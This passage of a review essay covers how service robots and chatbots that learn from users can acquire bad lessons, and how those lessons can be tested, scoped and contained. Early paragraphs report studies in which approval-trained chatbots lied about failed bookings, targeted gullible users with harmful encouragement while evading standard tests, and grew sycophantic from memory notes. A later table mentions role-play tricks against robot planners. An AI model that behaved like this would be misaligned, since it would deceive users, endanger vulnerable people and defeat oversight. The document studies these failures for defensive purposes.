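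The experiment covered four situations in which the researchers expected trouble: users asked for help with personal problems, advice about a risky choice, a booking, or views on politics. The booking system always failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of travelling. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four situations.

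Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran another version of the personal-problems test in which only 2% of users would reward such encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everybody else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly have shown the change, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it.

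The remedies worked only partly. Safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then discouraged people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

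The users were all simulated, and the researchers had decided which behaviour those users would reward. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

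Developers have continued to train on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emojis that users add to its replies. The developers chose hearts because they were common enough, clearly positive and linked to signs of long-term satisfaction, such as whether people kept using the chatbot. A signal could meet all of these criteria and still reward comforting falsehoods.

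By 2026, it was clear that a model can learn to please users without any training. In another part of their study, Liang and colleagues had users describe a painful event and ask for kindness. The models' notes about this affected later, unrelated conversations. When Sonnet 4.6 had to choose between a user's poem and a better one, it preferred the user's poem 55% of the time with such a note and 21% without. Notes about users who wanted tougher criticism had the opposite effect. They raised the share of sound arguments that Opus 4.7 found fault with from about 1% to about 60%.

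One proposed remedy for training on approval is to collect the rating later. For example, a traveller who rated the booking at the airport would not reward the lie. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes this idea as the inspiration for its system, which accepts corrections after the user has seen the result.

It is unclear how much of this applies to service robots, because few seem to train on satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) treats learning from people's feedback as one of three main approaches, alongside learning from task performance and from the robot's own internal motivation. The method is therefore well established in social robots, but none of the service robots described so far trained on a satisfaction score. The Texas researchers asked people whether the robot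 understood them, but used the answers only to evaluate it. The closest cases are Padmakumar and colleagues' penalty when users quit and ARMAR-7's use of complaints. The makers of current home robots haven't made clear whether customers' ratings affect training.

The Texas robot's question about whether it had done the right thing could still cause a similar problem. Someone who sends a parcel to another floor can't see whether it arrived, so a robot that learned from the sender's answer could earn a "yes" by reporting a delivery that never happened. It would be better to ask the recipient.

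A robot that learned to please its users might also have more influence than a chatbot. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare studies in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions, though other studies it reviews found no difference in trust. The 2% result is less reassuring for a home robot, because if the robot lives with one isolated person who depends on it, its only user may be vulnerable.

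### Asking the same question every day

Giving each permission a narrow scope could protect Nate's dinner, but it would also mean more questions for Ellen, who told the robot not to ask because its questions annoyed her. If her permission covers only one Friday, the robot will ask her again every Friday. She may start saying yes without listening, in which case the questions won't protect anyone.

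This is a serious objection, and people seem to want both fewer questions and more control. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication.

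Software agents have trouble remembering when people want to be asked before the agent acts. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users. A user might want the agent to act alone at work but check with them before writing to family. With a memory kept as a text file, the agents chose the right way of working 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% without memory. But in the 18 cases where a user wanted different things at work and in private, the agents got both right only 14.4% of the time with memory, compared with 21.8% without it. They often applied the preference from one setting to the other. When they were given the right preference for each setting, they almost always chose correctly.

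A remembered answer also stops the robot from asking when it should. Liang, Kruk and colleagues give the example of Kate, who says her favourite drink is Coke. When she is sleepy, the robot brings her a Coke without asking, and she explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. The researchers tested this kind of learning in simulated household tasks, with 40 simulated users whose preferences later changed. A system that could ask questions only before acting succeeded in 35.7% of tasks, compared with 44.8% for a system with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and rarely asked. A system that also accepted corrections afterwards succeeded in 68.8%. Correcting the robot afterwards works for drinks, because it can bring another one, but it wouldn't get Nate's curry back.

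The better answer to the objection is to let the possible harm decide when the robot asks. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives each kind of mistake a cost and has the software choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. An unnecessary question costs 1, acting on an ambiguous request costs 5 and carrying out an unsafe one costs 20. A question about an unsafe request costs 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to go ahead. If p is the probability that a request is clear and safe, and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, then

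expected cost of acting = 20 × (1 − p)

expected cost of asking = 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)

Acting has a lower expected penalty than asking only when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. Derner also tries higher penalties for asking, 2 if the request is clear and 3 if it is unsafe. The table shows how confident the robot must be in each case before it acts without asking.

| What might be wrong | Original cost of questions | Higher cost of questions |
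|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | 83% | 71% |
| The request is unsafe | 95% | 89% |

When people find questions more annoying, the robot should ask far fewer about small ambiguities but only slightly fewer about dangers. It can throw out the sandwiches if it is 85% sure that nobody wants them, but it should ask before throwing out an unlabelled bottle in the fridge, even if it is 85% sure that the bottle is not somebody's medicine.

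In tests on written household instructions, Derner's method had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. Across all the tests, it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. But it decided from an instruction and a description of the scene, without notes about the user. A broad note could make the model too confident that a request is clear, so the calculation would use the wrong p when the note was misleading.

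For this reason, the robot should ask or wait for a separate check before some actions, whatever is in its notes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes that AI systems in general act automatically when the risk is low, get human confirmation when it is medium, and get independent verification when it is high. In the office, the robot could clear used napkins by itself, ask about food in the fridge, and leave medicine alone until a nurse or pharmacist had checked it.

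The robot can also reduce repetition by asking about scope once. She and Chai's system did this when it asked about the heat pad. Ellen's robot could ask, "Every Friday after the team lunch, or just today?" If she says every Friday, it can save that condition with her name and stop asking her about those leftovers, though it would still ask about Nate's curry.

Answering questions like this takes effort too. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a robot's questions improved its learning but didn't significantly reduce the time people spent teaching it. The robot should therefore ask only about permissions that could do harm elsewhere, and give other permissions a narrow scope by default. The scoring rules in *LUDIUS* already work this way. They don't count a single observation as a habit, and they apply a hint that the robot may clear one cup from a table only to that cup.

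## Testing a learned change before it takes effect

A narrow scope limits the damage a bad lesson can do, but someone still has to check whether the lesson is bad. A release check is any test that a learned change must pass before it may affect a robot's behaviour. The Texas robot had a simple one. It retrained only after a "yes" to its question, but the question was about the delivery it had just made, not about what it would do differently the next day.

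*A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a stricter check for robots that navigate buildings. The software searches its logs for instructions that a model has repeatedly linked to the same place. It stores a link only if the instruction has come up at least three times and led to that place at least 80% of the time. The paper notes that this measures whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right. If the model wrongly took "the planner" to mean the stationery cupboard every time, the link would still pass.

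A fuller procedure could have five stages, and two lessons from the office illustrate what each can do. In the first, the robot learns that "planner" means the calendar, where a mistake would at worst waste a trip. In the second, Ellen tells it not to ask before discarding food, which could lead it to throw away someone's dinner or the medicine they keep in the fridge.

| Stage | What it can catch | Use in robots so far |
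|---|---|---|
| Restate the lesson to the user | A misunderstanding between robot and teacher | Some robots ask about single words; a summary of everything stored is a proposal |
| Record the source and scope | A lesson from the wrong person, or without its limits | Some robots record part of this |
| Replay old requests and simulated cases | Requests that used to work and no longer do | Researchers do this when they compare versions |
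| Trial use with the old version in charge | Mistakes that appear only in real use | A proposal for lessons taught by users |
| Monitoring with rollback | Rare or delayed harm | Some robots keep earlier versions; fixed rules for going back to them are a proposal |

### Restating the lesson and recording its limits

Before it stores the new meaning, the robot could say, "From now on, when anyone here asks for the planner, I'll bring the wall calendar. Is that right?" Asking "You want me to bring the calendar to Dana Reed?" would confirm only one delivery. Somebody who is happy to receive the calendar today may still reject the general rule, knowing that two colleagues keep paper planners on their desks.

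Existing robots have asked such questions about one word at a time. The 2020 Texas system, for example, asked whether "rattling" meant the same as "empty". Hu and colleagues propose that a household robot end each teaching session with a short summary of what it has recorded. The summary should distinguish this record from the gaps the robot has noticed but not filled, and it shouldn't suggest that the robot now knows everything it needs. A user could then catch a mistake, such as an answer attached to the wrong mug, before the robot acted on it.

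A plain summary would be less useful for checking the food lesson. "I'll throw leftovers out without asking" sounds fine to Ellen on a Friday afternoon, because she is thinking of the lunch in front of her. The robot would learn more by asking about a case she didn't have in mind, such as "If I find half a curry in the fridge on a Tuesday, should I throw that out too?" Even then, Ellen can explain only what she meant, and can't give permission on Nate's behalf.

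The robot then needs to store the answer with its limits. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that stores each rule with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the user feedback that supports it. The system compares each new correction with the existing rules, so that when a user changes their mind, it revises the old rule instead of adding a second one that contradicts it. The agent uses the same set of rules throughout each turn, and a new version can take effect only when the user next writes something. A robot would benefit from a similar arrangement, because it shouldn't switch to a new rule about food halfway through clearing a fridge.

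Kasneci and Kasneci would add an expiry date and a way to withdraw the entry. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, make a related proposal for self-driving cars and humanoid robots. They suggest storing each experience with the assumptions behind it, so that the system can check it again when sensors or rules change. For the planner, the main assumption is that people in the office use that name for only one thing. If somebody adds a paper diary to the robot's records, the system should check that assumption again.

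### Replaying old requests

Even a well-written record doesn't show how a change will affect the robot. Liang and colleagues found that a note's wording was a poor guide to the harm it did, so testers need to see the new version make some decisions before they can judge it.

The easiest way to test a learned change is to run stored requests through the old and new versions and list every difference. Suppose the change concerns the word "planner", which appears in three of the robot's 500 stored requests. The new version should interpret those three differently and the other 497 as before. If it also interprets "plan a route to the kitchen" differently, a person can spot the error by reading the few changes instead of all 500 requests. Software developers call this a regression test. Thomason and colleagues did a similar comparison by hand in 2019, when they set aside an overfitted parser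 and used the previous one.

Stored requests cover only what people have already said, so the test also needs invented cases. For the planner, these could include a request from another building, one made after a diary has been added, and "Take this to the event planner", where the planner is a person. For the food lesson, they should include Nate's curry, a birthday cake, sandwiches for a meeting that hasn't started, and insulin in a lunch box. The two lessons also need different pass marks. An occasional wrong guess about a planner might be acceptable if the robot asks for confirmation before setting off, but throwing away insulin in even one case should block the food rule, however high its average score.

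Replay works less well for whole conversations, because the log contains answers only to the questions the old version asked. If the new version asks something else, nobody knows what the user would have said. A simulated user can fill the gap, but it gives only the kinds of answer its designers thought of. The stored requests also come from people who had grown used to the old version and may have avoided words it didn't understand.

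### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new food rule makes no mistakes in a series of trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance has to be 5% or less. For a failure rate of 1%, the smallest n that works is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The table gives n for other rates, and how long a robot that finds uneaten food 20 times a month would take to encounter that many cases.

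| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| Below 5% | 59 | 3 months |
| Below 1% | 299 | 15 months |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 12 years |

If the robot fails once during testing, the 1% claim requires 473 trials instead of 299. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the robot will use the rule. For example, 299 Friday lunches without a mistake would not show how reliably the rule works on Tuesdays.

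Comparing two versions takes even more data. If the old version fails on a share p₁ of requests and the new one on p₂, the number of requests that each version needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 assumes two common choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 requests per version, and detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800.

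The Texas robot completed 35 goals in four days on the office floor. At that rate, 2,280 requests would take almost nine months, and Dana might have moved office again by then. The new meaning of "planner" affects only requests that contain the word. If people say it once a week, 299 relevant requests would take nearly six years.

Robot laboratories have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robots that handle objects often consist of only 10 to 60 trials on the real machine. After 10 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 60 it could still be about 5%.

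Several methods can reduce the number of requests needed. One is replay, which tests both versions on the same requests, so only the requests where their results differ matter. If six requests failed only with the new version and none failed only with the old one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the new version failed on every request the old one did, plus another 2% of requests, about 400 replayed requests would usually be enough to show the difference, compared with 2,280 live ones.

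Testers can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, provided they use a test designed for this. Snyder and colleagues start with an evidence score of 1 and update it after each pair of trials:

new score = old score × [1 + ξ × (result of the new version − result of the old version)]

Results run from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (task completed), so a robot that gets halfway earns partial credit. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each pair counts, and the software adjusts it as results come in. The testers conclude that the new version is better once the score reaches 20, which limits the risk of a false conclusion to 5%. If ξ stayed at 0.5, each clear win would multiply the score by 1.5, so eight in a row would be enough (1.5⁸ is about 26). Swapping the two versions tests whether the new one is worse. On data from real and simulated robots, the method needed up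 to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials.

With an ordinary test, checking the results five times during a trial and stopping at the first "significant" difference raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns of the same problem in robot laboratories when researchers run a few more trials because the first ones were inconclusive. The paper's stopping rule needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods.

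Simulation and pooled data can supply the large number of cases needed. A computer can run thousands of invented fridge cases overnight, but the resulting failure rate applies to the invented fridges, and Snyder and colleagues describe simulation as an imperfect substitute for the real machine. A hundred offices that each produce 20 food decisions a month would reach 299 decisions in under a week. No one could learn from these figures whether Nate wants his curry, but a company could test its learning software as a whole by taking thousands of user instructions and measuring how often the software turns them into rules that are too broad. That would be a better use of pooled data than trying to certify each household's lessons one by one.

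### Trial use with the old version in charge

In a shadow trial, the new version receives each request and records what it would do, while the old version controls the robot. This suits the food lesson particularly well because the old version asks before it discards anything, and each answer shows whether the new version would have been right. If Nate says "No, that's mine" about food the new version would have discarded, the new rule has failed the test, but the food has not been thrown away.

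Even a short trial can expose a rule that is far too broad. If acting without asking is wrong 40% of the time, the chance of seeing no mistakes in six varied cases is under 5%. But a rule that would throw away medicine one time in a thousand would almost certainly pass the same trial. The trial also depends on Ellen and her colleagues answering the robot's questions carefully.

Some robot designs should make shadow trials easier to build. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a system in which an assistant keeps the long-term memory and makes plans, while separate software on each robot handles movement and safety-critical execution. The two communicate through a small set of permitted operations. Two versions of the assistant could therefore plan side by side, with only one connected to the robot.

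After a shadow trial, the new version could take control of a limited part of the job. Online companies often do this by alternating versions. The ride company Lyft switched between two ways of matching drivers with passengers and compared the results before releasing the new one worldwide. Live testing was reasonable because a bad match delays somebody by a few minutes. A robot handling food could first put unclaimed leftovers in a marked box for a day instead of the bin, so that a mistake could be reversed while people found out whether the rule was right.

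### Monitoring and going back

Some errors will appear only after the new version is in use. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations decide beforehand which failures will lead them to withdraw a change, and name a person responsible for the system's safety. For the planner, the rule might be to restore the old version if users correct the robot at least twice in the next ten requests. If the new meaning were wrong 40% of the time, this rule would restore the old version about 95% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, the rule would cause a false alarm about one time in twelve. For the food rule, one justified complaint should be enough to withdraw the change.

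Undoing a learned change is simple only if the robot has kept the old version and can separate the bad lesson from later good ones. The CarryOn robot does this for one kind of learning. When its arm drops something, control software tries to pick the object up again, and between rounds of testing another program revises this recovery procedure based on earlier failures. The system keeps each version in a library, whereas user profiles hold only the latest preference. Wang and colleagues report that reusing the refined procedures raised recovery success from 13% to 80%.

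A rollback also needs its own test, because a deleted lesson can come back. Chen and colleagues argue that evaluators should let the system resume learning and then check again. In the office, someone could withdraw the new meaning of "planner", retrain the parser and see whether the robot still offers the calendar.

### A version with a mathematical guarantee

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents the formal version of this procedure, developed for reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The user chooses a minimum acceptable average score and a tolerated risk δ, such as 5%. The program then either proposes a new policy or reports that it has found no solution. The probability that it proposes a policy whose average score is below the minimum is at most δ.

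The program can judge a new policy without running it, by reweighting records of the old one. Each recorded episode gets the weight

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy takes this action / probability that the old policy took it)

Suppose the old policy responds to "planner" by fetching the calendar straight away 20% of the time and asking a question 80% of the time, while the new policy would fetch it 60% of the time and ask 40% of the time. Episodes where the robot fetched the calendar get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and those where it asked get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Multiplying each episode's score by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of how well the new policy would have done.

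With few episodes, that average could be high by luck, so the program calculates a lower bound that the true score should exceed with 95% confidence and compares that bound with the minimum. It uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it, because choosing and testing on the same data would tend to favor policies that happened to suit those episodes.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the bound. The strictest makes no extra assumptions but needs the most data. On a standard simulated problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, this method could improve the policy with 900 episodes, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. A less strict method based on resampling the data needed as few as 50 episodes. The program wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on this problem, well below the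 permitted 5%. The other tests used a small grid world and online advertising, so they provide no direct evidence about robots that learn from conversation.

The guarantee depends on conditions that an office may not meet. The future has to resemble the recorded past, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if it doesn't. The score needs known upper and lower limits, so somebody has to assign one number to losing Nate's dinner and another to losing insulin. The guarantee also covers only the average score, so a policy that saves everybody time could pass even if it does rare but serious harm.

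Old records may not be enough to test the food lesson. If the robot always asked before discarding food under the old policy, the records contain no episodes in which it discarded food without asking. The program then underestimates the value of a policy that never asks, and keeps the old one. That is the safer mistake, but adding more of the same records wouldn't correct it. Somebody would have to let the robot discard some food without asking, or run a shadow trial.

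*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adapts the method to self-driving cars, replacing the current policy only if the lower bound on the new policy's score is higher than the current policy's estimated score. Strict confidence levels may be hard to use with little data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compares its own method with the 2015 one, but runs the 2015 method at confidence levels of 10% and even zero, far below the 95% that made it attractive.

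### How bad changes pass good tests

A reviewer might accept any change that makes the robot at most one percentage point less accurate than the current version, perhaps because the change also saves time. Ten such changes could reduce the robot's accuracy from 98% to 88%.

Permissions can drift in the same way. "Throw out leftovers after the Friday team lunch" becomes "after any team lunch", then "any shared food", then "any food left overnight". Each version looks much like the one before, but the last allows the robot to throw out a curry that someone left overnight.

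*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in simulations of diagnostic software. In one simulation, each proposed update was slightly worse at either recognising ill patients or clearing healthy ones, and slightly better at the other. In another, the updates improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the share of ill patients that the last approved version recognised.

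| What each update had to match | Gradually worse updates | Updates that rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 79% | 70% |
| The last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The original version | 78% | 75% |
| Every version approved so far | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version let the software get worse. A fixed reference prevented this, but comparing only with the original let the software lose later improvements. The strictest rule did well in both simulations. It was slower to approve good updates when they came quickly, though the loss was small. For a robot, this suggests keeping a permanent set of test requests, along with the results of the original version and the best version since. A reviewer would then compare "any food left overnight" with what Ellen first said rather than with last month's rule.

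Repeated testing also raises the chance that a harmful change will get through. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful changes and a robot proposes 20 of them over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), written by the formal method's inventors, incorrectly put the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

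One remedy is to divide a fixed total risk among the tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 20 changes, each test could carry only a 0.25% risk, and the number of failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% would rise from 299 to about 600. Feng and colleagues use a more flexible scheme that limits errors within a moving window of time, because a fixed total spread over an endless series of tests would eventually leave too little risk for each test to approve any change.

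If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same 500 stored requests, passing becomes weaker evidence that it will handle new ones. Testers should therefore withhold some requests from the developers until the final check.

### Should a robot keep learning after release?

All these checks slow learning down, and some researchers think caution about learning after release has gone too far. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a reinforcement learning system should keep learning if it still receives a reliable score for its performance and its surroundings are too complicated to master in advance. They give four reasons a fixed policy becomes outdated: the system's own actions change how people behave, the surroundings change on their own, people's goals change, and new situations arise. An office robot faces all four. Its users learn which words it understands,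 Dana moves, the office stops holding Friday lunches, and somebody brings in a paper diary.

A fixed version has the advantage that testers can examine it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues argue that it will then either get worse as the world changes or wait for people to repair it, and that both carry risks. For systems that keep learning, they recommend continuous monitoring, repeated evaluation and a fallback policy that can take over if the system behaves unexpectedly.

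Their examples of success are Lyft, whose continually learning system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, and Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers. Cursor Tab retrains on users' reactions about every two hours, and programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often after it began learning this way. But Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it would need only half a second to collect the 2,280 requests required to compare two versions, while the Texas robot would need most of a year.

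Kasneci and Kasneci want AI systems to treat memory as a safety boundary with its own controls, because a passing remark, once stored, may later be taken as established fact. By default, a system should store little, let people review what it stores and let them withdraw it easily. Chen and colleagues add that a change that proved useful in one place is not automatically permitted elsewhere. The strictest form of this view allows changes only in reviewed releases. American regulators traditionally took this approach to medical software, approving only versions that stayed fixed.

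Feng and colleagues' simulations give this side some support. In one of them, the updates were worse on average, but shifting conditions made them look better at certain times. Software that approved updates automatically ended up recognising 63% of ill patients, while software that never changed recognised 77%. Using worse updates made the test deliberately harsh, but the result is a reason to doubt that a system that keeps updating always does better when conditions change.

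Both sides want monitoring and a way to undo changes. They differ mainly on whether a person must approve a change before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical software, in which an automatic procedure approves small changes and experts carry out a full review every couple of years. An office robot could use something similar. It should not have to wait for the next release to learn that Dana has moved. A new meaning for "planner" could also take effect the same day, if the robot kept asking for confirmation and could easily return to the old meaning.

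The food rule is a harder case, even by Behdin and colleagues' standards. They limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy score and accept that a robot vacuum cleaner in a home gets feedback only now and then. While Ellen's robot asks before it throws food away, every answer tells it whether it was about to make a mistake. Once it stops asking, it hears only from people who notice their food is missing and work out why. The change would remove most of the feedback that could show the robot the change was wrong, so a person should approve it first.

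## Limits that learning cannot change, and what the law requires

Tests and reviewers will miss some bad lessons, so designers also want limits that hold whatever the robot has learned. One approach is to split the robot's software in two. Users can change what the robot tries to do by talking to it, but a separate layer controls whether it may move, using rules that conversation can't change. If Ellen persuades the office robot to hurry, its planning software can set a higher target speed, but the motor controller still caps the speed near people.

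This split also makes testing easier. Engineers can test the speed cap against all sorts of requests, including absurd ones, and they don't have to repeat the test each time the robot learns a word.

Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes a similar structure for robots run by large general-purpose models. The model interprets requests and chooses skills. A body controller keeps the robot stable and enforces its physical limits without waiting for the model. A separate monitor watches for emergencies, such as a person entering the robot's workspace, and can slow or stop the robot under predefined rules. If someone says "Not the red cup, the blue one" while the robot is grasping the red cup, the model can change the goal, but the software must confirm that the arm has stopped before starting a conflicting movement.

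### How a contact shield works

Wang and colleagues built a layer of this kind into CarryOn, the system that keeps a profile of each user's preferences. CarryOn's VLA proposes a short sequence of arm movements, and a program called a shield checks the sequence before the arm moves.

The shield first works out what the robot may touch. A gripper has to touch the carrot it picks up, so treating everything as an obstacle would make the task impossible. A vision-language model reads the instruction and describes the target and the destination. Other software finds them in the camera image and uses depth measurements to locate them in three dimensions. The shield permits contact with the target, the surface under it and the destination where the task requires it. It treats everything else as an obstacle, including anything the software can't identify.

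The shield then predicts how the arm will really move, because an arm lags behind its commands:

acceleration = ω² × (goal − position) − 2ω × velocity

The goal is the commanded position, and ω describes how quickly the arm responds. The first term pulls the gripper towards the goal, and the second slows it so that it doesn't overshoot. A similar calculation predicts how the gripper will turn.

For each predicted step, the shield measures the distance from the gripper, and from anything it is carrying, to the nearest obstacle. It releases only the actions before the first step where a distance falls to a set minimum. If the VLA proposes six actions, the minimum is 3 cm, and the predicted distances are 12, 9, 6, 4, 2 and 5 cm, the shield releases the first four. It withholds the sixth action, although that position would be safe, because the arm would have to pass through the fifth position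 to reach it. If the first action is too risky, the arm backs away from the nearest obstacle and the shield checks the scene again.

Wang and colleagues tested the shield in 900 simulated attempts at tasks with obstacles. The VLA had already trained on 19,664 demonstrations of safe movement. The last column below shows the remaining attempts, in which the robot broke no safety constraint but didn't finish the task.

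| | Finished without a violation | At least one violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25.3% | 52.6% | 22.1% |
| An earlier filter (VLSA) | 25.4% | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| CarryOn's shield | 25.6% | 6.1% | 68.3% |

The shield cut violations from 52.6% to 6.1%, mostly by turning unsafe attempts into harmless failures. The share of tasks that the robot finished safely hardly changed, and it still failed about three-quarters of the time. The shield was less effective with three other models, including the same VLA before its safety training. With those models, 17% to 26% of attempts still included a violation.

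On a real arm with an obstacle in the way, the VLA completed the task without contact in none of 20 attempts on its own and in all 20 with the shield. Twenty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

The shield limits how the robot moves towards an object, but not which object it chooses. A user's profile can't change the shield's minimum distances. However, the instruction determines which object the gripper may touch, and the robot may interpret the instruction using what it has learned. If it has learned that "the planner" means Dana's paper diary, an instruction to pick up the planner makes the diary the target, and the shield lets the gripper close on it.

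### Permission to start moving

A robot can also check a request before moving. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* describes PHILIA, a system presented in July 2026 that does this. Its assistant can use remembered preferences to interpret a person's request, but it can only request operations on the robot's list, such as observing a scene or going to a named place.

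Before PHILIA passes on a request, it checks authorisation (the request is permitted), confirmation (somebody has approved it where approval is necessary) and readiness (the robot is connected, has located itself, has a map and is in a suitable posture). These checks don't rely on the conversation alone, so a stored note that "Ellen is always in a hurry" shouldn't let the robot set off without a map.

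PHILIA also allows each robot only one movement task at a time. If a second request arrives, fixed policies determine whether it replaces the first or is rejected. A stop command goes straight to the robot concerned, without planning.

The same part of PHILIA stores users' preferences and enforces authorisation, so the checks depend on keeping the two separate. If the assistant could edit the list of who may request what, a persuasive user could talk it into changing the permissions. The paper illustrates the system with household tasks such as packing a backpack and lifting a rubbish bag, but these demonstrations can't show how often the checks would stop a harmful request.

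### Rules that a program can run

Some ordinary actions become dangerous because of the situation, such as switching on a microwave with a fork inside, and a minimum distance won't prevent them. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard against such dangers. Before each action, a vision-language model analyzes the scene, retrieves similar cases from memory and writes short rules as code. The software runs the code and blocks the action if any rule detects a danger. For the microwave, a rule could check for metal inside.

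Other rules cover the order of actions. A rule may require the robot to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. When the robot is about to break such a rule, the guard inserts the missing action into its plan.

The researchers tested the guard in a simulated home with three kinds of robot planner, all using GPT-4o. Some instructions were hazardous, such as pouring water on a laptop, and others were safe. The table shows averages over the three planners.

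| Safeguard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazardous tasks as RoboSafe, but it also blocked most of the safe ones. AgentSpec's fixed rules rarely blocked safe tasks but missed most of the hazardous ones. RoboSafe clearly struck the best balance between stopping hazardous tasks and allowing safe ones, although its starting examples came from the same collection of tasks as the test, which may have helped. It also performed well when the researchers used role-play to trick the planners into dangerous actions, letting through 5.2% of the hazardous tasks.

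The guard was much weaker on long tasks where the order mattered. The share of plans that met every safety requirement rose from 10% to 37%, so most plans were still unsafe or incomplete. The tests on a physical arm covered only two dangers: swinging a knife and dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below. The guard stopped the arm both times.

RoboSafe adds new cases and their rules to its memory as it works, so it isn't a fixed layer. It keeps a rule only if the rule's code runs without errors, but a bad rule can also run without errors. A guard that learns this way needs the same kind of testing before release as the robot it protects.

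### The wrong person's medicine

Suppose Bob keeps his heart tablets in a white box in the office kitchen. Ellen once saw Nate carrying the box and told the robot it was Nate's. Nate, who takes tablets for hay fever, now asks the robot to bring him "my tablets". The robot fetches the white box, steers around everyone in the corridor and hands it to him.

The safeguards above could all work as designed and still let the robot give Bob's heart tablets to Nate. The shield treats the box as the target and finds a clear path to it. Nate has permission to ask for his own belongings, he confirms that he wants his tablets, and the robot is ready to move. A rule about sharp or hot objects doesn't apply to a small cardboard box.

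CarryOn refused to serve meat to a vegetarian because of its planning model, not its shield. The shield guards against collisions, so it would not have stopped the robot from serving the meat if the profile had wrongly listed the user as a meat eater.

Some harms are therefore much easier than others to prevent with a fixed layer:

| Possible harm | What a fixed layer can check | What it can't determine by itself |
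|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone | Distance, speed and force | Very little, if the sensors work |
| The robot drives towards the stairs | Its position on a map | Whether the map is up to date |
| The robot heats a fork in the microwave | Whether the camera shows metal inside | What is hidden under the food |
| Nate gets Bob's tablets | Whether the robot is carrying medicine | Whose medicine it is |
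| The robot throws away Nate's curry | Whether the robot is about to use the bin | Whether anybody still wants the food |

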